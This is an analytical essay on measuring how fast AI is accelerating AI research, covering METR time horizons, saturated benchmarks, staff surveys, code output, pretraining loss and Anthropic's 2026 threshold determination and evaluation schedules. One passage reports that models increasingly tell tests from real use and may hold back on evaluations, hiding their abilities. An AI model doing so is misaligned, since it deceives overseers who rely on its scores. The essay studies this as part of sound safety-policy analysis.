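METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do on their own. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its curve crosses 50%. The model itself may need much less time.

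From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon used to grow 3.3-fold a year and now grows tenfold. On a logarithmic scale that is

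7 / 3.6 ≈ 1.9

times as fast, which looks very much like Anthropic's doubled pace.

The resemblance may result from using human task time as the unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

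This can reverse the apparent trend. According to Anthropic, Claude models had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The horizon grew 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so progress seems to have slowed. But if we leave out the growth from 4 to 30 minutes, the horizon only tripled in the first year. That is 1.6 doublings, compared with three in the second year, so the pace seems to have almost doubled. Leaving out the easy stretch entirely exaggerates the effect, but a company would have to decide how much weight to give it before using time horizons in a trigger.

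The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis averages the successful attempts on each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the missing uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate. A trigger set at a particular horizon, such as the two-month horizon that the LessWrong essay proposed for OpenAI, could therefore fire about four months early or late even if METR had the trend exactly right.

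A trigger based on the trend would avoid this problem but needs time to detect a change. Suppose the doubling time suddenly halves to 1.8 months. Models would be at 1.5 times the old trend after two months and 2.2 times after four. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. With errors that large, a single model's result would not clearly stand out from the old trend for about four months. Results from several models would show the change sooner, if the company had trained several by then.

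### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score noticeably higher. Scores on SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs in public software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, in which models try to reproduce published results, they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. A company that relied on either test would now see no noticeable progress, however fast its models were improving.

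METR's tasks had the same problem. The January version had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even this larger set as nearly saturated. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which Cotra gave as 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or thirteen months of progress at the recent rate. The measurement therefore could not have shown whether the pace had doubled. For Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

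Harder tasks restore the measurement for a while, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks four times as long as today's horizon come within reach in about seven months. Because longer tasks also take longer to time, evaluators will at some point need more time to build a test than models need to outgrow it.

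New tasks also make estimates harder to compare over time. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours, and nine months later the best public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks. These figures can't show a slowdown or rule one out, because they come from different tasks and the first was very imprecise. Taken at face value, they would imply a doubling time of almost eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown. At the doubling time METR found, 12 hours would have become nearly 70 over the same period.

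Tests without a maximum score stay useful for longer. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, then measures how much the new model speeds it up. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that real training runs don't speed up by the same amount. The test is useful for comparing models, but a 52-fold score doesn't correspond to any particular pace of research.

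### Tests measure what is easy to check

Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. All three focus mainly on programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its score, because computers can check the answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but Epoch had too little earlier data on it to be confident.

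Models' judgement has lagged behind. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic repeated its test of research judgement on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models made the better suggestion only about 20% of the time.

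If judgement is the bottleneck in research, programming tests will overstate how much research has sped up. They could also understate it once models can do nearly all of the programming, because progress on the tests will then slow down, while a modest improvement in judgement could speed up research a great deal.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. METR researchers examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two apart, often because the setting looks fake. METR has also warned that capable models may hold back on other evaluations. A model that did so on research tasks would hide acceleration from the company, at least until staff noticed that it was far more useful in their daily work than its scores indicated.

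### Asking the staff

A survey can measure that usefulness within weeks of a new model's arrival, even before its release. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

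METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. That evidence came about three months too late for Anthropic's original decision. It would also be a poor basis for a trigger, because the acceleration would already have started by the time such reports appeared.

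Even careful respondents may not know how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and allowed AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had in fact made them about 20% slower. If they believed their tasks took 0.8 times as long as without AI, and the tasks really took 1.2 times as long, they overestimated their speed by a factor of

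1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5

An error of the same size would reduce the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's March poll to 2.7-fold. Under Cotra's square-root rule and the earlier assumption that software contributed half of past progress, overall progress would then be 1.3 times as fast as before, instead of 1.5 times. The developers in the trial used much weaker models and had less practice with them, so Anthropic's staff may not have made the same error. But Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think the poll overstated the gain.

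METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models and found signs of a substantial speed-up, but the method no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. Because the trial lost the tasks on which AI helped most, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. When someone runs three agents on three tasks for an hour, the time spent on each task no longer measures that person's productivity.

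An AI company could require its employees to take part, which would solve the first problem, but withholding its best model from some of them would slow its research. A survey avoids this slowdown, but respondents have to compare their work with an alternative they remember less and less well. One Anthropic employee reported not having personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position can still say whether the newest model is better than the last one, but has to guess how much they would get done without AI.

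### Counting code

Code output can be measured every day without relying on guesses from staff. But Anthropic thinks its eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity.

In July 2026 Kwa worked out what the eightfold increase would imply for researcher uplift if the new code were as useful as the old. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else they do. If code and other work combine as labour and experiments do in Cotra's model, the uplift is

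8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so they must be coding more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. This leaves them more time for everything else. If extra code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

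The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value, which would reduce the uplift to about 1.6. Kwa's best guess for the uplift is around 2.5, because AI already wrote most of the code before the latest large increase, so longer code can't explain much of that increase.

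The table applies Kwa's simple formula to Anthropic's figures, and then the same conversion from uplift to pace as before:

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with before AI | Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Each conversion takes a square root, so a large increase in code becomes a small increase in pace. The ninefold uplift needed to double the overall pace corresponds to 81 times as much code. Code output is therefore a good early sign of change but a poor measure of whether the pace has doubled. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled would be hard to explain through code alone. It implies that AI also helps a lot with other parts of research or that something besides AI contributed.

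A company can add a measure of quality by recording how often AI completes its tasks. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each one the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average of

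−log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

so it falls as predictions improve. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its record in November 2026. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should use this measure to compare models and set common safety standards. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

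*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take three years takes about five months.

Loss is useful for a trigger because it is available early. A company knows it before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan notes that it can help forecast how strong the finished model will be. It also doesn't saturate as ordinary tests do. But a sevenfold speed-up in loss doesn't mean that progress is seven times as fast, because the same fall in loss can bring different gains in capability.

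Loss can stay nearly flat while capability rises, as it did at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A trigger based on loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

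In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress doesn't show up in loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did among the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov doesn't know whether the leading companies' models follow the same pattern.

If they do, and if capability rises in proportion to the fall in loss, a sevenfold speed-up in pretraining should make overall progress about

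(7 + 1) / 2 = 4

times as fast. The capability indexes show no such break in their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR offered on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a reasoning model writes many before it answers, so a model could become much better at the first without an equal gain in the second. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

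The break in the loss data might also be partly measurement error. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The tokenization change came well before 2026, so it could distort the old trend but wouldn't by itself produce a break in February.

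Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on thresholds for loss and not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. If Ivanov's estimate applies here, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Loss is more useful as one of several warning signs than as a limit, especially while no company has a reason to work around it.

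### What caused the speed-up?

All the measures of pace have a further problem, which is that staff, computing power and AI can raise it together. In the growth model from earlier,

pace of software progress ∝ (staff × uplift)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

Suppose a company's software progress is three times as fast as it was two years ago, and it has 1.5 times as many researchers and 1.5 times as much computing power for experiments. Together, the added researchers and computing power explain a factor of 1.5. A fourfold researcher uplift would produce the remaining factor of 2, but so could something the company hasn't recorded, such as one unusually good idea.

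OpenAI's loss data offer a real example. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the break in early 2026 could have happened without help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model behind the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company solved its scaling problems, it could apply all the accumulated ideas and use the computing power it had added in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks any other explanation would have to be shown to be better.

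If gw is right, the date of the break shows when OpenAI put its research to use, and the research itself may never have sped up. The delay between doing research and using it could also hide a real acceleration. If AI made researchers twice as productive in January but the company didn't start its next large training run until June, the speedup wouldn't appear in the loss for months.

Comparisons across the industry can also mislead, because the most capable model may come from a different company each year. As nostalgebraist points out, progress at the frontier seemed to speed up in 2024 mainly because OpenAI sped up and overtook the other companies. A company that used an industry-wide index as its baseline could mistake a rival's breakthrough for the effect of automating its own research.

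Randomised trials like those Davidson proposes would separate the effect of AI from the other causes, because teams with and without the new model would have the same computing power and general stock of ideas. The trials would measure uplift, so the company would still have to estimate the effect on pace. Teams without the model would also benefit from code and results that their colleagues had produced with it, so the trials would understate the uplift.

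### Same data, opposite conclusions

Better measurements might still not produce agreement. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government and academia. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and the other slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things.

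People who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress could each explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other side. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the first group sees a sign of limited general intelligence, while the second blames poor software tools, which developers will soon fix. When AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress may reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so faster automation only means that research reaches the next obstacle sooner.

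Several different futures begin in much the same way, with AI writing more of the code and research speeding up somewhat. The disagreement is about what happens later. AI might remove each bottleneck as it appears, or improvements might become too hard to find even with AI doing the work. A few tasks might be hard to automate and hold back everything else. People might also keep discovering new kinds of work that research needs and AI can't yet do, in which case progress could be very fast while people remained essential.

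Toner and colleagues suggest watching AI's progress through four levels of research skill: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no tests for the top two levels, and expect little data on them until shortly before full automation. The time AI takes to move between levels may give some indication of when it will reach the highest. They also recommend tracking whether researchers keep finding new tasks that AI can't do. Hiring would be a slower sign, because a company might stop relying on its researchers well before it changed how many it employed.

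This disagreement matters for Anthropic's trigger, which requires that greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues. Two people with access to all the company's records could agree that progress had doubled and that AI was a plausible cause. They could still disagree about whether the trigger should fire if one expected the remaining tasks to be automated quickly and the other expected a long delay.

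## What happened when Anthropic's threshold was met in 2026?

Anthropic had to judge this kind of evidence several times in 2026. In February it thought its progress was steady. Nine months later it declared that it had met its threshold, one day after publishing its view that its newest model had not met it.

### February: a saturated test and a survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the rewritten policy and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to fully automating AI research, but that this possibility was harder to rule out than for earlier models.

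Anthropic's tests had largely stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set, in which a model improves machine-learning code and trains small models. It scored 0.613 on another set, which included scaled-down versions of Anthropic's past research projects. That test's designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule this out for Opus 4.6.

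That made a survey of 16 technical staff more important. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of work on its tools, the model had a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. By Anthropic's count, none of them thought so, though METR later found that the count treated a missing answer as a "no". The staff thought the model couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Under the square-root rule, doubled productivity would raise the overall pace of progress only about 1.2-fold, so the median estimate was no reason to suspect that the pace had doubled.

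Anthropic also tried to measure the pace directly by estimating how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match its successor, and comparing the results over time. Its best estimate was that progress had been relatively steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this. METR now dates the speed-up to October 2025. If that is right, Anthropic had been improving its models almost twice as fast as before for about four months when it gave this estimate.

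In its review of the February report, METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could serve as leading indicators.

### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had tightened the threshold only a week before that period ended.

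Anthropic now had leading indicators, and Zinner quotes its conclusion that they pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come from something other than AI, but it believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It judged that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

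Anthropic sounded less certain in a private version of the report that it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

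A company moving at 1.97 times its old pace falls only eleven days short of making two years of progress in one year. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. "Less than a factor of 2" was true of the estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Twelve weeks after the report appeared, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible, since something with a 30% chance of being true, for example, is plausible but still more likely to be false.

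What a company does at 30% depends on its burden of proof. Until February, Anthropic had to rule a threshold out. Under that rule, its private assessment of the pace would probably have fired the trigger by August. Under the new rule, Anthropic had to conclude that it had met the threshold, and it reached that conclusion 88 days after publishing the report.

### Two warnings to investors

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Companies use this document to tell investors about their business and its risks, and they amend it as things change before the sale.

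In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner compared the versions and found that on 2 November Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it had occurred. Given the February report, this probably refers to the speed-up of late 2025.

In the November amendment, Anthropic also forecast that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this forecast on internal estimates and on the models it expected to build. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

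### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Three days later METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

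METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, described this access as unprecedented. It included Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence is a capability index called AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind combines many tests into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. In Epoch's method, each model has a capability C and each test has a difficulty D. The model's expected score is

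1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The method then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a is 0.1 and a test has a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 160 would score 73%. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 170, the same models would score 12% and 27%. The harder test can therefore extend the scale once models saturate the first one. The index is still biased towards work with clear answers, because its tests are.

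METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025. dprkay reads the newer trend from METR's graph as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, so the last year's progress would have taken roughly two years at the old rate.

| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
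| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval is consistent with a doubling but does not show that one happened. If the errors are distributed roughly as the interval suggests, there is about a 40% chance that the index really rose more than twice as fast as before. METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement of "about 2".

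METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the comparison could understate its progress. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubled pace, but the second would leave it largely intact.

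According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and its newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. An outsider using only public models would therefore have found a smaller speed-up.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

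Anthropic's threshold requires only a plausible cause, and a true share of 50% would probably be enough. METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. This supports the condition that greater acceleration seem likely, but doesn't quite establish it, because an obstacle might not appear until AI has taken over more of the work.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and, according to METR, said it did so to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

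This reason is credible, because details of how a company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions covered several of the points that matter most for the trigger, including the analysis of bottlenecks, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, and forecasts for future models. Outsiders can examine the change in AECI, but they cannot check much of the argument about its cause.

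Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, since METR saw the unpublished evidence and still settled on a doubled pace. But METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore not have settled the matter.

### 9 and 10 November: two statements in two days

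Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November. In the passages Zinner quotes, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its prospectus again. It had now determined that it had met the threshold. The determination rested on the company's overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on results from the models it already had. It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model.

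Both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's progress across models. Suppose Mythos 5.2 helps Anthropic's researchers advance at 1.8 times their old pace, and the company expects the next model to raise this to 2.3 times within six months. Mythos 5.2 would not have doubled the pace, but the company would expect a doubling, and its policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

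Measuring the pace of progress takes at least two models, so a system card for one model is an awkward place to decide whether a company has met a threshold for pace. The card can be used to judge whether the model could replace the research staff, but a judgement about pace has to cover everything the company has built and expects to build. Anthropic wrote in the same card that it planned to publish more soon on its overall acceleration.

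Anthropic's determination did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed Anthropic's safety publications but not its securities filings could have missed that the threshold had been met.

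### Did the trigger fire early?

The case for an early trigger is that Anthropic acted before it was satisfied that its current models had doubled the pace. METR's main estimate from the index was also slightly below a factor of two. If Anthropic had waited for an observed doubling, it would presumably have acted later.

How much time Anthropic gained depends on what it meant by "future models". On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and its capability index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, which 机器之心 describes as Anthropic's strongest released model, and had a much lower loss.

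If Anthropic already had early results from that model on 10 November, its "expectation" was partly based on measurement. This would make the determination more reliable but less of an advance warning, because the faster research behind the model had already taken place. The charts make it more believable that Anthropic had good reason to expect a large gain, but they don't show how far along the model was on that day.

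Even on this reading, the trigger fired early only compared with waiting for firmer evidence. Anthropic also cited its overall rate of progress, which METR had just estimated at about twice the old rate. A forecast could have fired the trigger when progress was still only 1.3 or 1.5 times as fast as before, but that did not happen unless the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

### Did it fire late?

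On 6 November, before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, the trigger fired almost four months late. At double the old pace, the company would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time. The delay could have been longer, because the index rose faster from October 2025 and AI became a plausible cause at some point after that. METR and Anthropic both think other factors were more important at first, so the crossing probably didn't happen as early as October 2025, but it could have happened in the first half of 2026.

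The policy's wording leaves room for doubt about Cotra's conclusion. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant help from AI. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's comparison rate is too high, and the true acceleration is larger than it looks. The comparison rate is too low if progress over some earlier stretch of three model generations was faster than the average for METR's period.

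Progress also has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's figures make this harder to satisfy. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then run at 1.2 times its old pace, and the actual pace would be only

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as that. This matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before it was double the pace without AI.

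On a strict reading, then, the threshold would probably not have been met by observation alone, even if METR's central estimates were exactly right. Anthropic may not intend that reading, because its policy allows for causes other than AI. But whether the company was months late or somewhat early depends on how the threshold is read, and more data on capabilities would not resolve that ambiguity.

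### Or is it too soon to tell?

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to well past the threshold. dprkay's alternative, a jump at Mythos followed by a pace of 1.63 times the old trend, also fits the graph fairly well. If it is right, the year as a whole could look like a doubling even though the pace after the jump was lower. The forecast for the coming year would also be lower, unless another jump like Mythos was coming.

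AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. But the data also cover a narrower kind of progress than the policy does. METR limited its conclusion to capabilities on well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns aggregate capabilities. If models' judgement improved more slowly than their programming, the pace of aggregate progress might not double even if the pace of progress on AECI more than doubled.

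Waiting would help less than one might hope. If new models keep arriving at the same rate, the error in a fitted trend shrinks roughly with the length of the period to the power of 1.5. A second year of data would therefore divide the error by about

2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

If progress continued at exactly 1.9 times the old rate, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.2 at best, because this calculation ignores any remaining uncertainty about the old rate. By then, Anthropic would have made as much further progress as it used to make in almost two years. The interval would include 2 but also lower values, so it would not establish that the rate had doubled.

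## Could a speed-up outrun the schedule of checks?

Anthropic declared its threshold met between two scheduled risk reports. The August report was 88 days old by then, and the policy allowed the company to wait until mid-February 2027 for the next one. At double the old pace, those three months would have brought six months' worth of progress. Any fixed schedule has this weakness, because models change more between checks when progress is faster.

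### From three months to six

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to account for improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic knew that it might still overshoot a threshold, because it trains models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It therefore planned a safety buffer. The tests would raise the alarm while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous level. Suppose a model only just avoids setting off the alarm. By the next check it has grown at most fourfold, which leaves a factor of

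6 / 4 = 1.5

Training could continue within this margin during evaluations. If a model still exceeded the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but extended the three-month interval to six months. It explained that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the extra time had improved them. The short interval had also pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A longer interval is reasonable when progress is steady, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But it is riskier when progress speeds up, and in the same revision Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research, on the grounds that such research could lead to advances "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks".

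Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer from its policy. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. By May 2025, Anthropic required only informal forecasts of how models would do in the next round of tests.

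The six-month rule used calendar time because Anthropic had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and similar methods improved a model. A speed-up in these methods would therefore not have made the next check happen sooner. This was a serious gap, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training after the first stage.

### Risk reports and off-cycle updates

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both rules with a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must also produce an analysis if it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same if it determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, and it then has 30 days to publish.

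The rule for internal models matters more for a feedback loop, because a company can use its best model for research long before selling it. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no limit on how long that may take. Internal models automatically qualify only if Anthropic uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In August, Claude did none of the company's measured research work with full autonomy, although progress may already have been twice as fast as before. Until Anthropic uses a model for that kind of research, an off-cycle update depends on someone at the company judging it necessary.

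Since July 2026, a risk report may also leave out anything that happens after a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change to make its reports more thorough and avoid adding recent developments at short notice. The August report used the full 30 days. If staff start using a model the day after a coverage date, and nobody orders an off-cycle update, the model may not appear in a risk report for seven months.

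### OpenAI and Google check before deployment

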